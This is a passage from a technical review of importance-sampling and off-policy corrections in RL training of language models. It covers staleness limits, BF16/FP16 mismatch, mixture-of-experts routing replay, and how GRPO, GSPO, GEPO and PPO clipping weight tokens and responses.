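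*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes how TRPO calculates the update. It approximates the objective by gᵀΔ and the KL divergence by ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change, g the gradient and F the Fisher information matrix. The best step within the limit is then

Δ = √( 2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g) ) · F⁻¹g

F has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to store for a 7-billion-parameter model. The conjugate gradient method approximates F⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying F by a vector, and a line search then shrinks the step until the measured KL divergence is within the limit. Each multiplication and each trial step needs more passes through the network, so the method takes a lot of compute for large models.

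TRPO's theoretical guarantee bounds the expected reward from below but does not bound the variance of the ratios. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states that, for language models, the new policy's expected reward is at least the expected value of the ratio times the advantage, minus a constant times the largest KL divergence on any prompt. The guarantee holds with either direction of KL because both limit the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This distance never exceeds 1, but the variance of the ratios has no upper limit. In the earlier rare-event example, KL(μ‖π) is only 0.01 while the variance of the ratio is 100.

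PPO replaced TRPO's divergence constraint with a penalty or a clip (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Ma and colleagues combine a clip, a small learning rate and at most a few updates per batch, which is typical of current practice. These settings make a large divergence less likely, but unlike TRPO's line search, they don't check the divergence before accepting an update.

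### Limiting the age of the data

An asynchronous system can limit staleness by controlling when generation starts. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, describe a system with a maximum staleness η. It starts a new response only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of responses including the new one, B the batch size and i the number of updates made so far. The brackets mean rounding down. If the trainer takes responses in order, it will have made ⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ updates when it reaches response N. Subtracting i therefore gives that response's staleness.

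Suppose B is 512, the trainer has made 10 updates and η is 4. The system can start at most 7,680 responses in total. The trainer has used 5,120 of them, so at most 2,560 responses, or five batches, are in progress or waiting.

Setting η to 0 makes the system synchronous. If η is small, a few very long responses can stop the system from starting new ones, so Fu and colleagues recommend a generous limit and used 4 for coding and 8 for maths. They report a speed-up over synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs of up to 2.77 times in their abstract, but 2.57 times in their introduction. Final accuracy was as good or better.

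These limits may not suit other algorithms, because AReaL also uses a version of PPO that clips relative to a more recent policy than the one that generated the data. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) tested this change on 16 video games. Standard PPO performed worse when the data were even slightly stale, while the modified version lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old.

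Raising the staleness limit also has diminishing returns. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that once generation and training mostly overlap, more staleness adds little throughput but keeps increasing the risk of instability.

Staleness builds up both while the generator is writing a response and while the finished response waits for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures the two parts separately, which helps in choosing a remedy, because a shorter queue reduces only the waiting time and does little for a response that takes ten updates to write. Hardware layout also affects staleness. In a comparison in *KnitTrans* (2026), a system with separate processors for generation and training averaged about one update more staleness than one that used the same processors for both, even with the same staleness control.

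Some systems enforce a limit by discarding responses that arrive too late. This wastes the compute used to generate them and, according to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), can favour short responses. Long responses take more time to generate, so they are the most likely to arrive late. If hard problems need longer answers, the discarded data will come disproportionately from those problems.

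### Changing the weights in the middle of a response

AReaL and PipelineRL (Piché et al.) pause the generator in the middle of a response, load new weights, and then continue each unfinished response. The last tokens have therefore been sampled with nearly current weights when training starts.

The systems differ in how they treat the cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the generator doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. AReaL discards the cache after each weight change and rebuilds it with the new weights, which takes time. PipelineRL keeps the old cache, so the generator computes new tokens with the new weights but partly from results that the old weights produced.

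Piché and colleagues tested how much the old cache matters. They saved a checkpoint after every update, then switched through successive checkpoints while generating responses of up to 2,048 tokens, with a lag of up to 32. At three stages of training, these mixed responses stayed much closer to the newest policy than responses written entirely by an old checkpoint. Rebuilding the cache reduced the KL divergence only slightly.

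The maximum lag can overstate the divergence. In PipelineRL's main run, some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 50 updates. This maximum lag was higher than in any of the conventional runs, but the effective sample size (ESS) was similar to that of the conventional run with eight updates per batch.

PipelineRL's maximum lag is roughly the time it takes to generate the longest response divided by the time per update. If the longest response takes 160 seconds and an update takes 10, the maximum lag is 16 updates. Adding enough hardware to halve the update time raises the lag to 32, because extra GPUs don't generate a single response much faster. Scaling up a stable run can therefore make its data staler even if its settings stay the same.

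Piché and colleagues based the twofold speed-up they reported on a comparison of systems with different maximum lags. When they simulated both designs at the same maximum lag, PipelineRL's throughput was up to 1.57 times that of the other design. That figure assumes 128 GPUs, a batch of 128 and a lag of about 133 updates, which they say may be too high for many practical setups. With a batch of 2,048, the same amount of generation would correspond to a lag of about 8.

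### Fresh responses from an older model

Reusing a batch and generating with old weights both make the data off-policy, but they affect training differently. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) varies them separately, using i for the number of updates on each set of responses and v for the number of updates between refreshes of the generator's weights. With i = 10 and v = 1, the trainer takes ten steps on the same responses. With i = 1 and v = 10, it trains on new responses at every step, but the weights that produced them are up to nine updates old. Refreshing the generator less often reduces the time spent copying weights, which is considerable for large models.

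In experiments, GRPO with v above 1 matched or significantly outperformed on-policy GRPO, so mild staleness need not reduce accuracy. But these experiments used relatively small models on a single machine, so they could not measure the savings in a large distributed system, where refreshing the weights is slowest.

Mroueh and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in expected reward for one prompt. Let π_k be the current policy, π the policy after the update and μ the older policy that generated the data. With rewards between 0 and 1,

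J(π) − J(π_k) ≥ L − 2 · (1 − σ)/σ · TV(π, μ) − 2 · TV(π_k, μ)

where L is the expected ratio times GRPO advantage, σ is essentially the standard deviation of the reward under μ, and TV is the total variation distance. The last term depends only on how stale the data already are, so no choice of update can reduce it. The factor (1 − σ)/σ is 1 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and about 9 for one that it solves 1 per cent of the time. Divergence therefore weakens the guarantee most on prompts that are very hard or very easy.

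For long responses, the bound can become too weak to guarantee any improvement. In the earlier example of 8,000 tokens with a chi-square divergence of 0.001 per token, the total variation distance is about 0.84 under the log-normal model. If the current policy is that far from μ, the last term subtracts about 1.7. For a prompt with a success rate of one half, L cannot exceed 1, so the bound would not guarantee improvement even for an update that solved the problem every time. The experiments support the use of moderately old data better than the theorem does.

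### How rounding changes token probabilities

Training-inference mismatch begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, the 16-bit format that most language-model training uses, has no number between 1 and 1.0078. If a program rounds after every step, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each result rounds back to 1. Adding the two 0.003s together first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078.

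The order differs between generation and training partly because the two programs use different numerical routines. Ma and colleagues add that a single program may switch routines when the batch size changes, which happens constantly during generation as responses start and finish.

Small errors in the logits become relative errors in the probabilities. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the generator and trainer round a logit of about 20 to neighbouring values, the token's odds differ by 13 per cent. Calculating only the last layer in higher precision does not remove errors from earlier layers. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that this partial fix had failed to prevent collapse in earlier work.

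In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can also change which sub-networks, called experts, process a token. At each layer, a router picks the experts with the highest scores, so when two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny error can change which one is picked.

Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch between sampling and training on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They generated about 20 million tokens of answers to 2,048 maths problems and ran the same text through the training software. About 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The per-token KL divergence was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts.

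These values matter even without staleness. The earlier estimate, which assumes small, evenly spread differences, gives a sequence-ratio variance for a 1,000-token response of about 20 in the mixture-of-experts model and 2.6 in the other model. Occasional large mismatches would raise the true variance further.

### Switching from BF16 to FP16

Qi and colleagues reduce the rounding errors by using FP16, an older format that also has 16 bits but devotes more of them to precision.

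| Property | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for range (exponent) | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision (mantissa) | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 65,500 |

The steps between neighbouring numbers are eight times smaller in FP16. Both orders of addition in the example above would give 1.0059. When Qi and colleagues compared generation and training software on the same weights, the mismatch in sequence log-ratios was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

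They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 competition maths problems, selected because the model had solved each one in 20 to 80 per cent of 40 attempts. A sound algorithm should eventually reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on these problems, so failure suggests a fault in the training method rather than problems that are impossible for the model. They made four updates from each batch of 512 responses.

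With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 per cent in one training framework and 84 per cent in another, then collapsed. Adding capped token weights to correct the mismatch raised the peaks to 82 and 88 per cent, but training still collapsed. A correction that weighted whole responses and dropped those with large ratios was stable but slow, and reached 95 per cent. With FP16, the ordinary importance-weighted policy gradient reached 99 per cent without any cap or mask. This method scored 39 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 34 per cent for the stable BF16 method.

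Changing both programs to FP16 reduces the mismatch but also makes the trainer's gradients more precise, so this comparison alone doesn't show which change helped. Qi and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by keeping the trainer in BF16 and running only the generator in FP32, a 32-bit format. Training became fully stable. The improvement therefore didn't require a more precise trainer, which is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the instability. Generation was nearly three times slower, however, whereas using FP16 in both programs stabilized training with no loss of speed.

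FP16 also prevented collapse in a 3-billion-parameter model from another family and in a run that trained only a small set of added weights. It improved training for a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model too. Once the mismatch was small, the algorithms that Qi and colleagues compared performed almost identically.

The drawback of FP16 is its narrower range. Values above about 65,500 overflow, and very small gradients can round to zero. Training software prevents this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor before the update. All the processors must use the same factor and check for overflow at every step. Qi and colleagues expect overflow to be harder to manage in extremely large models. FP16 also doesn't reduce staleness, so it can't replace a staleness limit.

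### Replaying the generator's routing decisions

Ma and colleagues remove the routing differences by recording which experts the generator chose for every token at every layer and having the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still calculates its own scores for those experts and weights their outputs by these scores, so the router keeps learning.

Suppose each token uses two experts. The generator scores three experts at 2.000, 1.501 and 1.500 and picks the first two. The trainer's scores are 2.000, 1.499 and 1.500, so on its own it would pick the first and third. With replay, it uses the first and second, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38 calculated from its own scores.

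Replay halved the KL divergence between the programs, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, and cut the number of tokens with large differences by a factor of ten. The table shows the best average accuracy on four maths benchmarks in training runs of up to 180 steps.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
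| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with replay | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with capped weights | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with capped weights | 69.2 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |

The runs with one update per batch are the most informative because their data are fresh, so staleness can't explain the collapses. After step 60 of the fine-tuned model's GRPO run, the programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10 per cent of tokens. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01 per cent. Replay may also help in a way unrelated to importance ratios, because without it the trainer updates experts that weren't used to generate the response. Each result comes from a single run, but replay also prevented collapse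 on a software-engineering task and in a second mixture-of-experts model.

Replay increased the time per token by 3.45 per cent and used up to 2.5 GB of extra CPU memory per machine. The generation software must be able to return its routing choices, and responses that span several weight versions need special handling.

An earlier form of replay records the trainer's routing before the first update and reuses it for the rest of the batch. Zheng, Lin and colleagues explain that this reduces the effect of staleness, while replaying the generator's routing addresses both staleness and training-inference mismatch. The earlier form has no effect with one update per batch, because the trainer's routing has not yet changed. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that, of the changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, replaying the generator's routing is the most important for stability.

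Even with replay, sequence ratios vary widely for long responses. At a per-token KL divergence of 0.00075, their estimated variance is 3.5 for 1,000-token responses and about 160,000 for 8,000-token responses.

### When a single token sets off collapse

An acceptable average mismatch can hide a few extreme tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes this problem in a model that the Chinese company Meituan was training to answer questions about images. Entropy and training-inference mismatch rose together, and the model began to produce garbled text. Often only one or a few tokens in a response were badly mismatched, with a probability above 0.4 in the generator and about 0.01 in the trainer. For the other tokens, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001.

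Meituan tried truncated importance sampling, which caps large weights, and a related correction, but both delayed the rise in entropy by only a few training steps. This may be because the token's importance ratio is about 0.01/0.4, or 0.025, so a cap on large weights does not affect it. A token-level correction gives this token little weight but leaves the following tokens near full weight, a weakness that Tian and colleagues also found with very old data. Averaging the ratios over the response doesn't help either, because one ratio of 0.025 among 1,000 tokens lowers the geometric mean only to 0.996.

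Meituan instead discarded any response in which a token's two probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. It also discarded responses whose entropy was unusually high for the batch. According to the company, this kept the noisy responses out of training, and reward then rose steadily. The final method used both filters, so its success doesn't show whether the mismatch filter alone would have been enough.

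The mismatch filter uses differences in probability, so it can miss large importance ratios. A token whose probability is 0.0001 in the generator and 0.01 in the trainer has a ratio of 100, but the difference is less than 0.01. The filter also removes a larger share of long responses. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, the filter discards about 1 per cent of responses with 1,000 tokens and nearly 10 per cent of those with 10,000.

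## Choosing between token, sequence and group ratios

Fresher data and better-matched software reduce the divergence between the policies but rarely remove it, so practitioners still have to choose how much of a response each importance ratio covers. Token ratios leave part of the mismatch uncorrected, and full sequence ratios vary too much in long responses. Two recent algorithms, GSPO and GEPO, replace the exact ratio with averages that are meant to vary less.

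In the table, r_t is the token ratio at position t and T is the length of the response.

| Ratio | Weight on token t | What it corrects | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | r_t | The choice of token t after a given prefix | Worst case grows with T² | Low |
| Prefix | r_1 × … × r_t | Reaching the prefix and choosing token t | None if the advantage is right for the learning policy | Grows exponentially with t |
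| Full sequence | r_1 × … × r_T | The whole response | None | Grows exponentially with T |
| GSPO | (r_1 × … × r_T)^(1/T) | Very little in long responses | Approaches that of using no ratio | Very low |
| GEPO | Response's probability under π divided by a group average under μ | No part exactly | Present even when the policies are identical | Usually low when the policies are far apart |

Take a response of four tokens with token ratios of 1.5, 0.8, 2.0 and 0.5. The first four methods weight its tokens as follows.

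| Token | Token ratio | Prefix ratio | Full sequence ratio | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.05 |

The methods differ most in how they weight the last token. The token ratio halves that token's gradient, even though the learning policy is 1.2 times as likely as the sampling policy to generate the response up to that point.

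### How token ratios bias the gradient

Token ratios don't correct for how often the sampling policy produces each prefix, which can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a response opens with A or B. The sampling policy picks each half the time, and the learning policy picks A 80 per cent of the time. The next token is X or Y, and the policies agree on its probabilities, so its token ratio is 1. After A, X earns 0.5 more reward than Y. After B, Y earns 1 more than X. Averaged over the sampling policy's prefixes, Y earns 0.25 more than X, but over the learning policy's prefixes, X earns 0.2 more than Y. If an update shifts the probability of X equally after A and B, token ratios will therefore favour Y when the learning policy would gain from X.

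If an update makes X more likely after both openings, its benefit under the learning policy is proportional to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With token ratios, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, so training moves the model towards Y. Prefix ratios of 1.6 after A and 0.4 after B correct the estimate to 0.2.

More data would not fix this error because, as Han and Hu show, token ratios give an unbiased gradient for a different objective. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes that objective as the value of the learning policy's actions when the sampling policy generates the text before and after each action.

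In a series of blog posts on training-inference mismatch, Li and Liu (2025) put the bias of token ratios on the order of T²Δ, where Δ is the largest divergence between the policies on any one token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same T² growth for the error in the predicted change in reward.

At any position, switching from the sampling policy's token choice to the learning policy's changes the expected reward by at most 2ε. By position t, the two distributions over prefixes differ by at most (t − 1)ε, because each earlier token adds at most ε. Averaging over the wrong prefixes therefore causes an error of at most 2 × 2ε × (t − 1)ε at that position. Adding up all the positions gives

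|error| ≤ 4ε² Σ (t − 1) = 2T(T − 1)ε²

Doubling the length T roughly quadruples the bound. With 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 on any token, the bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Li, Liu and colleagues also derive tighter bounds that grow with T^1.5 and T, which come to 35 and 8.2 respectively. With extra assumptions about the total variation distance, the lowest bound is 4.1. This guarantee, which they describe as non-vacuous, certifies an improvement only if the predicted gain exceeds 4.1, although no real gain can exceed 1.

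The actual bias is probably much smaller, because the derivation allows every token to change the expected reward by as much as 1. The tokens' true advantages are successive changes in the expected reward, so their squares sum, on average, to the reward's variance, which is at most 0.25. Over 4,096 tokens, the typical advantage is therefore below 0.008. The T² result explains why token ratios become less reliable as responses get longer, but it is a poor estimate of the bias in a particular run.

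### Sequence ratios remove the bias but add variance

The full sequence ratio covers the prefix, the current token and everything after it, so it has no bias. Li and Liu state that its variance grows like (1 + χ²)^T, the exponential growth derived earlier for independent tokens.

Larger batches reduce variance but not bias, so they favour sequence ratios when responses are short and samples take little compute to generate. In the earlier 8,000-token example, no feasible batch is large enough to control the variance, and the biased token ratio usually gives the more useful gradient.

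*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation for a training framework, recommends token ratios while the policies are close and sequence ratios once the mismatch is significant. But sequence ratios also vary most when the mismatch is large, so Li and Liu favour capping them, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

### Prefix ratios leave out later tokens

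The full sequence ratio multiplies the gradient of an early token by the ratios of every token after it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that these later ratios are unnecessary if the advantage depends only on the text up to and including the current token. Given that text, the product of the later ratios averages exactly 1 under the sampling policy, so leaving them out doesn't change the expected gradient and lowers the variance of the weight whenever the policies differ on later tokens.

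The reduction is largest at the start of a response. The table uses 8,000 tokens, each with a chi-square divergence of 0.001, and assumes that token ratios are independent.

| Position | Variance of prefix ratio | Variance of full sequence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 54 | 3,000 |
| 8,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The prefix ratio's variance, averaged over all positions, is about 370. This is roughly an eighth of the full ratio's variance, but still far too high for a batch of ordinary size.

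The idea comes from per-decision importance sampling, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000). An action can't change a reward that has already arrived, so they weighted each reward only by the ratios of the actions before it. If a game gives one reward after move 3 and another after move 50, the first reward needs three ratios instead of fifty.

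Most language-model training gives a single reward at the end of the sequence, and every token can affect it. Per-decision importance sampling then needs the full sequence ratio, so it does not reduce variance. Prefix ratios avoid the full ratio only if there is a separate estimate, such as one from a value model, of how well the learning policy would do after each token.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues instead give every token the advantage of the whole response, as GRPO does, which breaks the condition in their proof. Suppose that, after a certain opening, the sampling policy reaches the right answer 10 per cent of the time and the learning policy reaches it 90 per cent of the time. With prefix ratios and final rewards, the opening is credited with the sampling policy's success rate of 10 per cent. The full sequence ratio would correct this to 90 per cent. Their method therefore corrects for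 the prefixes but still has some bias.

Their algorithm, CTPO, also clips the prefix ratio. The spread of the ratio's logarithm grows roughly in proportion to √t, where t is the token's position, so a fixed limit would rarely affect early tokens and would often affect late ones. CTPO therefore widens its limits at the same rate. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters to solve maths problems by writing and running Python code, with up to 8,000 tokens per attempt. CTPO had a higher average score than GRPO and GSPO at both sizes. Part of the gain came from the widening limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix ratio.

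### Ratios between state distributions

In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), Liu, Li and colleagues avoided multiplying ratios along the path to a state. They weighted each action by

d_π(s)/d_μ(s) × π(a | s)/μ(a | s)

where d_π(s) is how often the learning policy visits state s, and d_μ(s) is how often the sampling policy does. The first factor equals the average product of ratios over all the paths the sampling policy takes to that state. Averaging removes much of the variance if many paths lead to the same place.

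Suppose a robot can enter a room through either of two doors. The sampling policy uses each door half the time, and the learning policy uses the first door 80 per cent of the time. The path ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, but both policies always reach the room, so the state ratio is 1. The robot's actions in the room therefore need no correction for the door it used.

State ratios rarely reduce variance for text, because the state is the entire prefix and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. If a response opened with A or B, that token remains in the prefix, and the state ratio is still 1.6 or 0.4. In general, the state ratio for text equals the prefix ratio up to the previous token. To reduce the variance, a trainer would have to treat different prefixes as the same state, for instance when two solutions have reached the same equation. It would also need a second model to learn the state ratios,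 because prefixes almost never occur twice and so the ratios can't be estimated by counting visits. Errors in either step would add bias.

### GSPO's geometric mean

GSPO takes the T-th root of the full sequence ratio, where T is the number of tokens in the response. This gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the root, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate wildly, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits. GSPO gives all the tokens in a response the same weight and clips whole responses.

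"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) objects to GRPO's token ratio because the ratio relies on one sampled token from each next-token distribution, while importance sampling works by averaging over many samples. This objection isn't convincing, because training averages over many tokens and responses, and GSPO also has only one sample of each full response. The paper's stronger argument is that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. But GSPO's ratio, the geometric mean of the token ratios, provides almost none of that correction.

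*ReSPO* (2026) shows why. Weighting the sampling policy's responses by the T-th root is equivalent, for responses of length T, to aiming for a distribution proportional to

μ(y)^(1 − 1/T) × π(y)^(1/T)

With 1,000 tokens, the exponents are 0.999 and 0.001, so the target is almost exactly the sampling policy. The strength of the correction also depends on length. If responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an average log-ratio of 0.001, GSPO weights both by 1.001, while their full sequence ratios are 1.1 and 2.7. Li's documentation uses the geometric mean only to decide which responses to reject, where treating long and short responses alike is an advantage.

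GSPO's ratio affects training mainly by determining which responses are clipped. Zheng, Liu and colleagues set the clipping limits to 0.9997 and 1.0004. These limits correspond to full sequence ratios of 0.74 and 1.49 for a 1,000-token response, and 0.09 and 25 for an 8,000-token response. As with PPO's clip, a successful response contributes no gradient if its ratio is above the upper limit, and a failed response contributes none if its ratio is below the lower limit.

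GSPO's clip becomes more one-sided as responses get longer, because the log of the geometric mean of the token ratios settles near minus the per-token KL(μ‖π). At the earlier KL of 0.0005, this mean is typically 0.9995, already below the lower limit. If the ratios were unrelated to rewards, about 71 per cent of failed 8,000-token responses would lose their gradient, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of successful ones, so GSPO would learn mostly from successes.

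Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with four updates per batch. GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, but learned more from the same amount of computation. It also worked without routing replay, which GRPO needed. After a single update, about 10 per cent of the experts chosen for the same response had changed, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply.

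"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" attributes GSPO's stability to its low sensitivity to individual tokens, which is true of its weights but not of its clipping. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token ratio of 1.5 pushes the geometric mean past the upper clipping bound of 1.0004 if all the other ratios are 1. The experiment supports combining nearly equal weights with strict filtering of responses, but it doesn't show that the geometric mean corrects the mismatch.

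### GEPO's group denominator

GEPO, from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, divides each response's probability under the learning policy by an average that all the responses to the same prompt share:

w_i = π(y_i) / ( Σ μ(y_j)² / Σ μ(y_j) )

The sums run over the group. In the implementation, each probability is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which keeps the values for long responses from becoming too small to use.

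Suppose three responses have sampling probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 by this measure. The denominator is the sum of their squares divided by their sum, or 1.29/1.9 ≈ 0.68. If the learning policy is identical to the sampling policy, every ordinary ratio is 1, but the GEPO weights are 1.18, 1.03 and 0.59. GEPO therefore gives more weight to responses made of likely tokens even when there is no policy mismatch to correct.

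In return, an unlikely response can't get an extreme weight from a tiny denominator, because the group shares a denominator that is never smaller than the plain average of its sampling probabilities. The numerator never exceeds 1, so if those probabilities average 0.6, no weight can be above 1.67.

The earlier rare-event example shows how much a shared denominator based on ordinary probabilities can change the estimate. An event with probability 0.01 under π and 0.000001 under μ has an ordinary ratio of 10,000, which produces a variance of about 100. GEPO instead divides by the average sampling probability, which is almost 1, so the event's weight falls to 0.01 and the variance nearly disappears. But if the event is the only way to earn a reward of 1, the estimated expected reward is about 0.00000001 instead of the correct 0.01. GEPO's variance is low here because the newly learned behaviour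 contributes almost nothing to the estimate.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the weight is biased but call the bias mild. They prove that the error in the average advantage is below ‖π‖/‖μ‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of π's squared probabilities, and estimate this bound at about 1. Since they also assume that no advantage exceeds 1 in size, the bound rules out very little. Their measurements are more reassuring, with the estimated bias averaging 0.072 for GEPO and 0.075 for GSPO over 512 training steps.

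### What GEPO's theorem guarantees

GEPO's main theorem compares the variance of the ordinary ratio with that of a weight that uses the exact average sampling probability, Σ μ(y)², as its denominator:

Var(ordinary ratio) − Var(group weight) ≥ exp(KL(π‖μ)) − C

The proof has two steps. By the inequality used earlier, the average squared ratio is at least exp(KL(π‖μ)). The remaining terms involve the group weight, and their worst possible values give C = n² + 1, where n is the number of possible outputs. The theorem therefore guarantees a lower variance only if

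KL(π‖μ) > log(n² + 1)

which is about twice the logarithm of n. For one token from Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936, the threshold is 23.9. For responses of 1,000 tokens, n is 151,936 to the power of 1,000, and the threshold is about 23,900. The earlier example of 1,000 tokens had a KL divergence of 0.5, so the worst-case guarantee is irrelevant to ordinary training.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reply that the worst case requires a sampling policy that gives every output the same probability, whereas language models concentrate their probability on a few. Under a uniform policy, the group weight equals the ordinary ratio and does not reduce variance. They generated 128 tokens with Qwen3-1.7B and measured A, the square of Σ μ². It averaged 0.432, far above the worst case of 1/n².

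This measurement covers next-token distributions, where n is the vocabulary size, not distributions over whole responses. Using 0.432 in the proof lowers the threshold for one token to a KL divergence of about 1.2, which is still large. Distributions over longer responses are less concentrated because probability spreads over more possible continuations. If every position were independent and had the measured value, A for a 1,000-token response would be 0.432 to the power of 1,000, and the threshold would be about 840. That is much lower than 23,900 but still more than a thousand times the divergence in the example.

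The weight in the theorem also differs from the one in the code. The theorem assumes probabilities that add up to 1 over all possible outputs, but the code uses geometric means, which don't. The code also weights each μ(y_j) by itself, even though likely responses already appear more often in the group, so its denominator tends to be higher than the theorem's. The variance can still fall at a much smaller KL divergence than the theorem requires, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

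### GEPO, GSPO and GRPO with delayed data

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,290 maths problems with data up to 64 updates old. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks at the best and last checkpoints.

| Method | Best | Last | Last compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | – | – |
| GRPO | 56.6 | 55.8 | +1.7 |
| GSPO | 58.4 | 46.4 | −7.7 |
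| GEPO | 62.6 | 60.8 | +6.7 |

GEPO gained the most accuracy and kept most of that gain, although its accuracy on AIME 2024 still fell from 42.6 to 37.5 per cent. A test on the 1.7-billion-parameter model changed only the type of ratio. Accuracy fell from a best of 38.6 per cent to a final 36.8 with token ratios and from 42.0 to 21.3 with GSPO's ratio, but ended at its best of 43.5 with GEPO's.

GEPO's stability also depended on a KL penalty. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended at its best score with a coefficient of 0.005, but its accuracy fell from 38.9 to 25.1 with a coefficient of 0.001. The group denominator therefore did not prevent collapse by itself.

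GRPO stayed stable partly because it learned little. Its best score was 2.5 points above the untrained model's, and smaller policy changes leave less divergence between updates. Its token-level clip also removes a token with an extreme ratio without giving the rest of the response an extreme weight. *On the Theory and Practice of GRPO* (2025) describes the GRPO update as the policy gradient at the old policy plus a bias term. With token ratios near 1, that gradient is outdated but not very noisy, which would fit GRPO's slow, steady progress. The KL penalty probably helped too, since GRPO collapsed in the 1.7-billion-parameter runs that had neither delay nor penalty.

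GSPO's drop need not conflict with the Qwen team's results, because the two experiments involved different kinds of divergence. In the Qwen team's mixture-of-experts model, routing changes caused erratic jumps in individual token probabilities, which tend to cancel when averaged over a response. When data are 64 updates old, the policy has since moved in a consistent direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. GSPO also depends heavily on its narrow clip. If the upper limit were PPO's usual 1.2, a 1,000-token response could become about 10⁷⁹ times as likely before losing its gradient. A comparison with GSPO is therefore informative only if researchers tune its clipping limits separately.

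## Limiting extreme ratios with fixed thresholds

GSPO and GEPO replace the exact ratio with an average. A more common approach keeps the token or sequence ratio and puts a fixed limit on it. Clipping, truncation and masking can all use the same limit, but they treat a sample's gradient differently once its ratio passes that limit.

### What each rule does to the gradient

Each sample adds the product of a weight, its advantage, and ∇ log π to the update. With no limit on its size, the weight is the importance ratio r.

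| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| No limit | r |
| Truncation at c | r up to c, and c above it |
| Masking above c | r up to c, and 0 above it |
| PPO's clip | r, or 0 once r has passed the limit in the direction the advantage favours |

Truncation is easy to implement incorrectly. If the software differentiates the capped ratio itself, any ratio above the cap is a constant with zero gradient, so truncation becomes masking. Implementations avoid this by treating the capped ratio as a fixed number and multiplying it by the gradient of log π.

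### PPO's clip, case by case

PPO maximises the smaller of r·A and clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where r is a token's ratio and A is its advantage. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token has a ratio of 1.5. If its advantage is 1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. PPO uses 1.2, which is a constant, so the token has no gradient. If its advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. PPO uses −1.5, so the gradient remains, with a weight of 1.5. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) derives the gradient for every case.

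| Advantage | Ratio | Weight | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 0.8 | r | Raises a probability that has fallen, but slowly |
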